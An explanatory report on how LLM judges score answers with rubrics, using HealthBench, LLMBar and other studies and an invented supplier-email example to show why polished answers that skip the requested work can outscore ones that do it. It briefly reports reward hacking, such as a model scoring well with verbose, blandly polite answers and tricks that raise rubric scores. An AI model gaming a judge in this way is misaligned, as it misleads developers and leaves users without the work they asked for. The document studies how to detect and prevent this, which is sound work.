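# Task completion in rubrics for LLM judges, and why polished answers can outscore the requested work

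## How a judge model scores with a rubric, and what counts as completing the task

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Developers grade this text to compare models and, increasingly, to supply the reward when training new ones. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge. They usually give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria, most often with points or weights. The judge applies these criteria to each answer to produce a total score.

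An answer can be accurate, well organised and pleasant to read without containing the work the user requested. If the judge's rubric gives points for those qualities and few or none for the requested work, that answer can score higher than a plain one that delivers it. This section covers what a judge works with, what kinds of rubric there are, and what counts as the requested work.

### What the judge receives and returns

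Some tasks don't need a judge, because a program can compare the answer to a sum with the correct number or run code against tests. Research reports and medical advice can't be checked this way. Older automatic measures scored such answers by counting the words and phrases they shared with a reference answer, a good answer written beforehand. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) explains that these measures tend to agree poorly with human preferences on open-ended requests, because an answer can differ a lot from the reference without being any worse. A judge can assess an answer without a reference to compare it with.

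In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the user's request and one answer, and returns a number. The instructions printed in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ask the judge to rate the overall quality of the response from 1 to 10, where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent. They don't define quality any further. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also names helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *Rubrics as Rewards* has two other versions, one in which the judge also receives a list of criteria and one in which it receives a reference answer as a benchmark. In all three of the paper's versions, the judge returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

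A judge can also work through the criteria separately. Gunjal and colleagues tried this as well. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of those decisions divided by the total weight. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), the judge receives the clinical case, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. Each case has 30 criteria, so each answer gets 30 decisions. If the judge's output is garbled, the criterion counts as unmet. This takes more computation than a single rating, but a physician who doubts the total can find the decision that seems wrong, which a single score such as 7 out of 10 does not allow.

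Judges can also work pairwise, where the judge receives the request and two answers and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function from an instruction *i* and two answers, *r*<sub>m</sub> and *r*<sub>n</sub>, to a choice of *m* or *n*. Under that definition, one answer always wins, even if both have missed the task. Scoring one answer at a time allows both to receive low marks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade students' mathematics, treats this method as the more important one where absolute judgments matter, as they do in grading by rubric.

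Answers that are scored separately can also be compared by seeing which score is higher. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) derives preferences in this way. When its judges compare two answers directly, it presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, since a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order doesn't correct for poorly chosen criteria. The sample pairwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation as criteria. An answer that explains at length how to do a job has an advantage on depth of explanation over an answer that just does the job.

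### Kinds of rubric

People often confuse the rubric with the judge. *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey of the field by Liu, Jin and colleagues, defines the rubric as the standard and the judge as whoever applies it. A judge model can score without a rubric, and people can also apply rubrics themselves.

Rubrics came to AI from schools and universities, as did the main distinction between them, which is whether they are holistic or analytic. A holistic rubric leads to one overall mark. ASCD, an association of educators, defines an analytic rubric as one that divides the work into distinct elements or traits so that each can be judged independently. Western Michigan University's *Rubrics 101*, a guide for teachers, notes that holistic grading is quicker because it requires fewer decisions, but doesn't show learners which elements matter most. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured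 Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a more fine-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a proposition that is either true of the answer or not. *ClinConsensus* uses criteria of this kind.

In practice the two styles mix. When Gunjal and colleagues give the judge all the criteria at once, they tell it to consider them together and return one rating, so the judge scores an analytic list holistically. Liu and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and point out that it hides how much each criterion contributed to the rating.

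Neither holistic nor analytic marking guarantees that a judge will deduct points for missing work. A holistic judge may mark an answer down heavily for omitting the requested item, or it may give a high mark for presentation, and readers can't tell from the score alone which consideration prevailed. Analytic marking is easier to inspect, but a judge that keeps strictly to its list of criteria can't deduct points for a failure the list doesn't cover.

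Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the request. A general rubric is used for many requests. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with four criteria: the answer is factually correct, fully answers all essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. The second and fourth criteria address whether the user got what was needed, but the judge has to work out what the essential parts and practical needs are.

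A request-specific rubric states beforehand which parts of an answer are essential. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A language model wrote the rubric using a reference answer. The two criteria with the highest weight, 5, require the answer to apply the right formula and to clearly recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours. Explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction has weight 4, and interpreting the patient's base deficit has weight 2. An essay on acidosis that never gives a dose would fail the dose criterion. Under the general rubric, its score would depend on which parts the judge considered essential. Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with the general rubric did worse than those trained with specific ones, and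 they attribute this to requirements that the generic criteria missed.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the standard example of request-specific criteria. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user request that the model under test must answer. Zheng and colleagues, who compare HealthBench with their own benchmark, report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

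Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available and limited to between 0 and 1. One of its examples concerns a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, with falling blood pressure. The most points go to the action the patient most needs: an answer earns 10 for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. It earns 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. On these four criteria, an answer that mentions fluids but neither directs the clinician to emergency help nor gives a dose gets 7 −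 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, so its score is raised to 0.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects to the weights, saying that the physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one element above another. A later version of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' work and a score that corrects for answer length. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that adjusted score on the grounds that length can influence automated evaluation.

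HealthBench also labels every criterion with one of five "axes": accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Other work has adopted these labels. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on reasoning about hospital patients, tells a language model to include at least one criterion from each axis when writing its rubrics. None of the five axes is task completion. Instruction following is the closest, but a rubric can include a criterion for every axis and still not check whether the user received what they asked for.

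### Completing the task

Here, "deliverable" means what the user asked to receive, such as an email, a repair to a program, or a decision between two options. An answer completes the task if it supplies the deliverable and meets the requirements without which the deliverable would be useless to the user. Task completion is therefore narrower than overall quality.

One is completeness, which Ravichandran and colleagues describe, for the HealthBench label, as whether the answer includes all the essential and relevant information. An answer can do very well on this without containing the deliverable, because it can cover every relevant point about a document without writing the document. An answer can also deliver what was requested but be less complete, as when a short letter leaves out some background that the recipient does not need.

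Instruction following is closer to task completion, but a request usually contains several instructions, and some matter more than others. Someone who asks for a polite letter in French, under a page long, has given at least four. Polite advice in French on how to write a letter, also under a page, follows three of them but isn't a letter. Task completion also includes requirements that users expect an answer to meet but never state, and Han and colleagues have a category for these. For example, someone who asks for a message cancelling an order is unlikely to add that it must identify the order.

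Correctness and task completion overlap, but they are not the same. An error-free general essay can still be useless for the user's purpose. A letter with the wrong order number fails the task, even if its layout is right and it looks finished. Some facts therefore have to be right for the task to be complete, while others can be slightly off without much harm.

Form, which includes length, headings, lists, tone and fluency, can be treated as decoration only when the user did not ask for it. One of the HealthBench requests that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce is for an outpatient progress note summarising a visit. Such notes have a conventional layout, and a clinician who has to file one has little use for a friendly essay containing the same facts. A hospital may require a particular template for its discharge letters. A law office may want every opinion to follow prescribed steps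 in order, and may send back an opinion that skips one, even if its conclusion is sound.

The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model contain a small example of this. One sample criterion is that the answer includes the words "The final answer is (B)". The instructions treat it as optional, a matter of formatting, in a list of general examples, but as essential for questions whose format requires such a conclusion. Whoever writes a rubric therefore has to decide for each request which points of form are part of the deliverable.

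### The supplier's email

This report uses an invented example from here on. A user pastes in notes about an order and asks for a 150-word email to the supplier cancelling it. Answer A is an email that cancels the order. Its wording is plain and its paragraphs are a little uneven, but the user could send it as it is. Answer B is a polished guide to writing cancellation emails, with headings, a checklist and sensible advice about keeping on good terms with suppliers, but it doesn't include an email.

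Suppose that the judge scores both answers with a general rubric of five criteria, each out of 5.

| Criterion | A: the email | B: the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4 | 5 |
| Structure | 3 | 5 |
| Tone | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20** | **24** |

The guide wins by four points, and nearly all of its individual marks are reasonable. It is clear, accurate and warm in tone, and its structure is better than the email's. Only the 4 for helpfulness looks generous, though a judge might give it because the advice would help somebody write the email. If a stricter judge gave the guide 1 for helpfulness, its total would fall to 21 and it would still win.

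### Where the error can enter

The rubric in the table above has no criterion for whether the answer contains an email to the supplier, so a judge can apply every line carefully and still pick the wrong winner. Rubrics that a language model writes in one attempt can have this problem. Liu and colleagues observe that such a rubric covers only what the model manages to list, with no mechanism for detecting omissions.

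Adding the criterion may not be enough if its weight is small. If "contains an email ready to send" earns one extra point, the guide still wins, 24 to 21. Equal weights can have a similar effect in a long list. Zheng and colleagues give their physicians a bank of 73 general criteria to consult. One is whether the answer addresses the user's core request directly near the beginning, and another is whether it presents information in structured or visual formats. If both end up in the rubric for a case, they count the same, because *ClinConsensus* does not weight its criteria. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious different errors are. Liu and colleagues name task completion as an item that may deserve more weight than the rest. A developer can go further and make it a gate, a condition that an answer must meet before anything else counts.

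The judge can also mark the criterion wrongly. Suppose the rubric requires an email, at a high weight, and the guide includes a section on what to put in the subject line and how to sign off. A careless judge might mistake this section for the email and award the points. This mistake is easier to make when a criterion combines two demands. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a user demands one final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. A criterion worth 5 points requires the answer to respond to the query and to recommend professional advice. The answer declines to give a diagnosis and suggests seeing a professional. It receives the 5 points, with an explanation that mentions only the suggestion. Declining was probably the right medical decision, so this doesn't prove the answer was bad. But in a case like the supplier's email, the half of the criterion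 that the explanation leaves out could be the half that matters.

A result of 24 to 20 can come from a missing criterion, a weight that is too low, a wrong mark, or some combination of these, and the totals don't show which. Finding the cause requires the rubric, its weights and the judge's decision on each item. The fix depends on the cause. Improving the list of criteria helps little if the judge misapplies it, and a more careful judge can't correct for a rubric that doesn't mention the email.

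## What the scoring formula allows

In the supplier example, the guide beat the email by 24 to 20 under a rubric with no criterion for the email. How much adding one would help depends on the rule that turns the judge's marks into a score. The effect of each rule follows from arithmetic and holds even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### What one failure costs

Most rubric scores are normalised weighted sums. Take a rubric with *m* criteria, where criterion *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub>. The judge's decision *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Then

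score = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>m</sub>*s*<sub>m</sub>) / *W*

where *W* is the total weight. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1. If it fails criterion *c* and meets all the others, the top line loses *w*<sub>c</sub>, and the answer keeps

1 − *w*<sub>c</sub> / *W*

Failing a criterion lowers the score only by that criterion's share of the total weight, whatever the criterion is about. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails the only one that matters to the user but meets the rest still scores 0.90. With thirty, the number in each *ClinConsensus* case, it scores 0.97. A developer who adds criteria to make a rubric thorough therefore reduces the penalty for failing the central one, unless they also raise its weight.

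Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, call this quantity failure score retention. They calculate it only for core criteria, which are those that most of a panel of five simulated experts call essential. For each rubric, they report the worst case, which comes from the core criterion with the smallest share. This worst case averaged 0.95 across 60 rubrics written by human experts.

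One teaching example is a request for a memo on whether to freeze something named Palisade for external review. The bad rubric gives 5 points each for the right filename, a reported error figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for recommending that the freeze be held. A memo with no recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 0.94. The good rubric gives the recommendation 5 of its 9 points, so the same memo can score at most 0.44.

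Retention is based on an answer failing one criterion and meeting all the rest, which isn't always possible. If a rubric also requires the email to give the order number and stay within 150 words, a guide with no email should fail those criteria too. Retention is then an upper limit on what the guide can keep. It comes closest to the real score when the other criteria are about qualities any text can have, such as clarity and tone.

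Under a weighted sum, points from one criterion can replace points lost on another, which is called compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics as training rewards for medical and other models, explains that when a model becomes more likely to meet a criterion, its expected score rises by that increase times the criterion's share of the weight, however hard the criterion is. At equal weights, deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care adds as much to the score as reminding the patient to drink fluids, so the score gives no extra reward for improving on the harder one first. The paper argues only about what the score rewards, and doesn't claim to prove that training will lead models to pursue the easier points.

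### Adding the missing criterion

Suppose the developer adds a sixth criterion to the supplier rubric, "contains a sendable email that cancels the order". The judge marks it from 1 to 5, like the others, and gives the email 5 and the guide 1, so both now total 25.

The answers tie because the guide leads by a total of four points across the other five criteria, and four is the most the email can gain on the new one. If the marks started at 0 instead of 1, the email would win by 25 to 24, so the choice of scale can decide the result. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that a reward based on rubric points can't separate two answers with the same total, whichever criteria they met. The paper's alternative weights each criterion by an estimate of how well it discriminates between answers. This can break a tie, but the method doesn't guarantee that the answer that did the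 job will win.

Doubling the weight of the new criterion gives the email 30 and the guide 26. The email now correctly ranks first, but the guide still has 26 of 35 possible points, or 74%. A developer who compares the two answers will pick the email, but one who scores each answer separately and accepts anything above 70% will also accept the guide.

With yes-or-no criteria, the core criterion is sure to decide which answer scores higher only if it has more than half the total weight. Otherwise, an answer that meets every other criterion scores at least as high as one that meets only the core criterion. Two criteria can't both have more than half the weight, so if a task has two indispensable requirements, such as cancelling the right order and addressing the right supplier, no set of weights can make both of them decisive.

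Calling a criterion "essential" doesn't stop an answer from making up for failing it elsewhere if the formula turns the label into a weight. Gunjal and colleagues write that weights ensure that factual correctness counts for more than style, whether a developer sets them by category or by number. An answer does lose more points for failing on correctness, but it can still make up the loss with enough points for style. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives "hard" and "soft" criteria fixed weights in a normalised score. An answer loses more points for failing a hard criterion than a soft one, but it can fail a hard criterion and still score well.

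### Gates and groups

A gate prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for failure on the criteria it covers. *CARE* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, multiplies the ordinary score by the judge's decision, 0 or 1, on each of a set of hard constraints, so one violation reduces the score to zero. *CARE* uses these constraints to block tricks a model has learned for raising its score, but the same formula works for task completion. If the sendable email is a gate, the guide scores 0 and the email keeps its 25 points out of 30.

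Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a more forgiving gate for tasks that involve images and text. They object that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", and they divide criteria into essential and additional ones. Each essential criterion can fail, be partly met or be fully met. The reward is zero if any essential criterion fails or if two or more are only partly met. An email that cancels the order but runs to 170 words might pass this gate if length is its only partly met criterion, but a strict gate on length would reject it.

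A cap is softer still. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells its judge to give no more than 40 for the corresponding score when a factual claim essential to the deliverable is false. In the supplier example, capping the total at 40% of the points would leave the guide with 12 out of 30.

The developer can instead sort the criteria into a few conjunctive groups, each of which earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses two to five groups in place of lists of 20 to 30 items. For decisions about urgent medical care, the groups cover ruling out dangerous causes, investigating further, and deciding where the patient should go. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For the supplier's email, a suitable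 failure clause would cancel the credit if the answer explains how to write the email instead of writing it.

In the supplier rubric, one group could hold the sendable email, accuracy and helpfulness, and another could hold clarity, structure and tone. Count a mark of 3 or more as meeting a criterion. The email then satisfies both groups and the guide satisfies only the presentation group. The four rules give these results:

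| Rule | How it treats the sendable email | Email | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One of six equal criteria | 83% | 83% |
| Weighted | Counts twice | 86% | 74% |
| Gated | No email, no score | 83% | 0% |
| Conjunctive groups | Needed for half the weight | 100% | 50% |

The guide keeps half its score under the last rule because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* still adds the groups together. Grouping leaves fewer units to offset one another, but a pass in one group can still make up for a failure in another. If the pass mark rises from 3 to 4, the email's 3 for structure makes it fail the whole presentation group, and the two answers are tied again at 50%.

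Grouping also changes what a model gains by improving on one criterion. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion *i*, and let *W*<sub>k</sub> be the combined weight of the group *k* that contains it. If the criteria are independent of one another, the paper's formula for the marginal reward is

∂E[*R*] / ∂*p*<sub>i</sub> = (*W*<sub>k</sub> / *W*) × the product of *p*<sub>j</sub> over every other criterion *j* in the group

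The left side is the rate at which the expected reward rises as the model gets better at criterion *i*. The right side is the group's share of the weight times the chance that the answer meets the group's other criteria. Getting better at one criterion therefore raises the expected reward much only when the answer is likely to meet the others.

The grouped rule gives a model a larger reward for doing what it usually leaves out than for improving what it already does well. For example, a model might write the requested email one time in ten, while its answers are accurate nine times in ten and helpful nine times in ten. If it became accurate every time, its expected reward under the grouped rule would rise by 0.0045. If it instead wrote the email two times in ten, the reward would rise by 0.0405, nine times as much. Under equal additive weights, each improvement would earn 0.017.

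### What strict rules cost

The most obvious drawback of the conjunctive rule is that partial work earns nothing. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest version of the rule to a benchmark of more than 1,600 conversations. The rubrics average between six and ten criteria, depending on the type of conversation, and an answer passes only if the judge finds that it meets all of them. An answer that misses one criterion out of ten gets the same result as an empty answer. This makes sense for testing whether a model followed every instruction, but it can't show whether a failing model is close to succeeding.

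This also conflicts with ordinary advice on writing rubrics. Aich and colleagues count bundled requirements as a fault because a judge can't give consistent partial credit for them, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* tells its judge not to turn a broad criterion into an all-or-nothing test. A developer can reduce the conflict by having the judge decide each item separately and combining the decisions in code. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, the judge reads each group as a single description and gives it one verdict.

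Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria. Suppose a judge grades a perfect answer on ten criteria, with an independent 5% chance of error on each. The additive score would average 0.95, but under a rule that requires all ten, the answer would pass only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A gate on one criterion would wrongly reject it 5% of the time. This is a reason to gate only what the user can't do without. Judges can also be too lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cases where a criterion requires two things and the judge accepts the answer after finding one.

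Examiners who grade people face the same difficulty. Onishi and colleagues (2018) studied 251 doctors who took Japan's certification examination in primary care, which has four components. When they combined the components into one score, so that strength in one could make up for weakness in another, the score's reliability was 0.86. When they simulated a rule that candidates must pass all four, the consistency of the pass–fail decisions was 0.33. These are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much consistency the strict rule loses. But a loss is plausible, because three of the four components had reliabilities between 0.54 and 0.69, and under the strict rule a chance failure on any one is enough to fail the candidate. Onishi and colleagues also give reasons for accepting lower consistency, including patient safety and the need for doctors to be competent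 in each of several distinct skills.

In training, strict rules can leave a model with little to learn from. A common method, which Yu and colleagues use, samples eight answers to the same request and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that request. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight will fail about 66% of the time. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sampled sets had identical rewards. The trained model still did better than one trained on the sum when judged against separate criteria from physicians.

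Giving no training signal isn't always worse than giving one. If none of the eight answers contains the requested email, an additive score still ranks them, and the training method rewards the most polished guide for scoring above average. A gate gives all eight zero, which provides no training signal. Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each set so that small differences show, but they limit the stretching when every answer fails an essential criterion, because otherwise the best failing answer could receive full credit.

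### Too narrow and too broad

Educational testing has names for what went wrong in the original supplier rubric. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two major threats to the meaning of a score. The first, construct under-representation, occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, which is the quality it is supposed to measure. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which the test is too broad and scores reliably rise or fall with something other than the construct. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment.

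If a rubric is meant to measure how well an answer serves the user's request, omitting a criterion for the email is construct under-representation. Aich and colleagues give a similar case, a request for a 200-word email with a subject line. The rubric gives 10 points for a professional tone and 5 for grammar and spelling, but none for length or the subject line, so an answer that fails either requirement can still score 1. Adding a gate wouldn't help, because the rubric has no criterion for these requirements that could serve as one.

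Points for polish are an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, a form of construct-irrelevant variance in which extraneous features let some people score too high. In the original table, the guide led by one point on clarity, two on structure and one on tone, which accounts for its entire four-point margin. Scoring the answers again wouldn't remove this advantage, because a judge can consistently prefer the neater text. A gate doesn't remove it among answers that pass either, so the more decorated of two sendable emails could still win.

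Messick warned that deciding what is irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability to use mathematics. The supplier rubric has the same problem with tone. The email's tone mark reflects how the message will sound to the supplier, which is part of the work the user requested, while the guide's reflects how pleasantly the model addresses the user. The rubric adds both to the total as if they measured the same thing.

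## Experiments that set polish against doing the task

The scoring arithmetic shows that a polished answer can win without doing the task. To measure how often real judges choose such answers, researchers build pairs in which the better-looking answer is known to be worse, and count how often a judge picks it. Ordinary comparisons can't measure this because the more polished answer may also be the better one.

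### How LLMBar builds its pairs

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 such items, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each item has an instruction, two answers, and a label for the answer that follows the instruction. The team wanted labels that didn't depend on taste. In two earlier collections of human preferences, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, people agreed only 66% and 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On a sample of 80 LLMBar items, researchers who hadn't helped choose the items agreed 94% of the time.

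The natural set has 100 items from existing preference data, where Zeng and colleagues repaired or removed items without a clear winner. The other 319 items form the adversarial set, in which the answer that misses the instruction tends to have the better tone or format.

The largest adversarial subset has 134 pairs. For each instruction, a program searched the same dataset for the most similar other instruction, with a cap on similarity so that the two tasks differed. A weak model with 7 billion parameters answered the original instruction. The rival answer was the dataset's existing reply to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. That reply may be good, but it answers a different request. The guide in the supplier example has the same flaw, since it would be an excellent reply to somebody who asked how to write a cancellation email.

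For another 92 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 more, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly for an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. It usually failed, producing answers that were either correct or obviously bad. The researchers made the last 46 pairs by hand.

They then filtered the candidates to keep the difficult ones. Four judges built on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. ChatGPT's low scores on this set are therefore partly a result of this selection.

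### What judges scored in 2023, and which prompts helped

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two. When simply told to choose the better answer, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural set but only 73.1% of the adversarial set, where human experts agreed 95% of the time. Judges built on ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 did little better than guessing on the adversarial pairs, and sometimes worse. Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are trained on preference data to score answers. These were right 31% and 38% of the time, so they chose the answer that missed the instruction in roughly two pairs out of three.

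Better prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial set from 73.1% to as much as 82.8%. Most of the gain came from the simplest change, a short list of rules that included "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction". The rules alone raised accuracy to 80.8%. The best result came from combining them with two further steps, in which the judge wrote its own criteria for a good answer to that particular instruction, in effect a small rubric, and answered the instruction itself to produce a reference.

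| GPT-4's accuracy on | Pairs | Plain prompt | Rules, own criteria and own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring instructions | 134 | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Instructions written by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| Unhelpful answers written by GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Pairs made by hand | 46 | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Average of the four subsets | 319 | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| Natural set | 100 | 93.5% | 96.0% |

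The combined prompt helped most on neighbouring instructions, the subset closest to the supplier example. A judge that has just written its own cancellation email can identify the guide as a different kind of text. The prompt did slightly worse on the deliberately unhelpful answers, a drop equivalent to two of the 47 pairs.

Asking the judge to reason before choosing, in addition to giving it the rules, lowered its accuracy on the adversarial set from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned further towards the superficially appealing answer. They also asked the judge to compare the answers in both orders and reconcile any contradiction. This made its verdicts more consistent, but a judge can prefer the wrong answer in both orders, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the rules alone, at 80.1%.

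The researchers fixed the right answer in advance, so a wrong verdict on these pairs is an error by the judge rather than a difference of taste. The pairs don't isolate the cause of the error, because the two answers often differ in length, tone and author as well as in whether they do the task. The error rate on these pairs also can't be used alone to predict mistakes in ordinary use, which depend on how often such pairs occur. Suppose a judge gets 27% of them wrong. If one comparison in fifty is of this kind, the judge will pick the wrong answer on such a pair about once in 185 comparisons. If half are, it will do so more than once in eight. The natural set can't be used to estimate how often such pairs occur, because Zeng and colleagues altered or removed the unclear cases that ordinary use would include.

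### How newer judges do

Developers have since replaced the models that got those scores, but small judges still often misjudge the same pairs. *VERA* (2026) presents a method for training judges and reports their accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial set, averaged over the four subsets and both answer orders as in 2023. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way reached 65.0%, compared with 59.6% for the better of the existing training methods tested. At 14 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 57.1%. Even the larger judge scored below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached with a plain prompt in 2023.

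In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen judges on the adversarial set, including larger recent models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, to see whether a judge that contradicts itself is also more often wrong. They measured self-contradiction on a separate set of 650 questions, each with six answers. Every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and they counted the pairs where the judge changed its preference when the order was swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six. For GPT-5-Chat the figures were 14% and 44%.

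Judges that contradicted themselves more often also tended to make more errors on LLMBar. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orderings of the thirteen judges matched exactly. This is partly expected, because when a pair has a clear winner and a judge's two verdicts conflict, at least one verdict must be wrong. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, for example by picking the guide in both orders. The rank correlation also doesn't measure any particular judge's accuracy.

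Newer models do much better than older ones on a related test, JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, agreed with the label on 66.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. GPT-5.4 agreed on 81.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%. On RewardBench, a larger collection that includes pairs from LLMBar, GPT-4o agreed on 88.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 95.6%.

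We therefore can't assume that the best judges of 2026 fail on a quarter of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, as GPT-4 did in 2023. But JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and its wrong answers aren't chosen for their polish. A judge might identify the correct solution to a mathematics problem and still accept good advice about an email as a substitute for the email. RewardBench includes LLMBar pairs, but its overall score doesn't show how a judge did on them.

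The choice of test also changes which judges look good. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer human experts preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who picks a judge because it agrees with people's preferences may get one that is poor at recognising correct work.

### How judges weigh the criteria they are given

In LLMBar, the judge only picks a winner. With a rubric, it also matters whether the judge gives each criterion its intended importance. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Style Outweighs Substance* using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. Its judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's and records a preference on a five-point scale. They changed the judge's instructions so that it also gave a separate preference on each of five criteria: completeness, conciseness,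 style, safety and correctness. The instructions did not rank the criteria by priority.

They then calculated each model's score on each criterion and overall, and measured how strongly each criterion's scores correlated with the overall scores across models. The table gives the average correlation for a panel of four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
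|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges "implicitly reweight" the criteria, favouring style and completeness. They point to a small model that ranked above GPT-4 with verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers, which they call stylistic reward hacking.

But these correlations don't show how much weight the judge gives each criterion. Models that write well also tend to get more facts right, so their scores on both can rise together, and correctness has a high correlation too. The direction of influence is also unclear, since the judge might pick a winner for some other reason and then give that answer a high mark for style. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria aren't necessarily independent.

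Their other experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it changes the answers and keeps the judge's instructions the same. They altered all of the top-scoring model's answers in one way, then had GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, judge them. Changing one important fact in every answer, for example by turning "always" into "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making the wording bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%.

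The judge deducted more points for a sarcastic tone than for a false statement, but the two changes aren't equal in size, since the sarcasm runs through the whole answer and the error appears in one place. The small penalty could mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the error little weight, or that it often failed to recognize that the statement was false. Weighting correctness more heavily would help only in the first case, while a reference answer might help in the second.

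Neither experiment tested task completion directly. None of the five criteria covers whether the answer does what the user requested, and none of the edits replaces the requested work with something else. The edits show that form can move a judge's verdict more than a factual error does. That makes it more plausible that a judge would prefer the guide to the email, but LLMBar's neighbouring instructions test this more directly.

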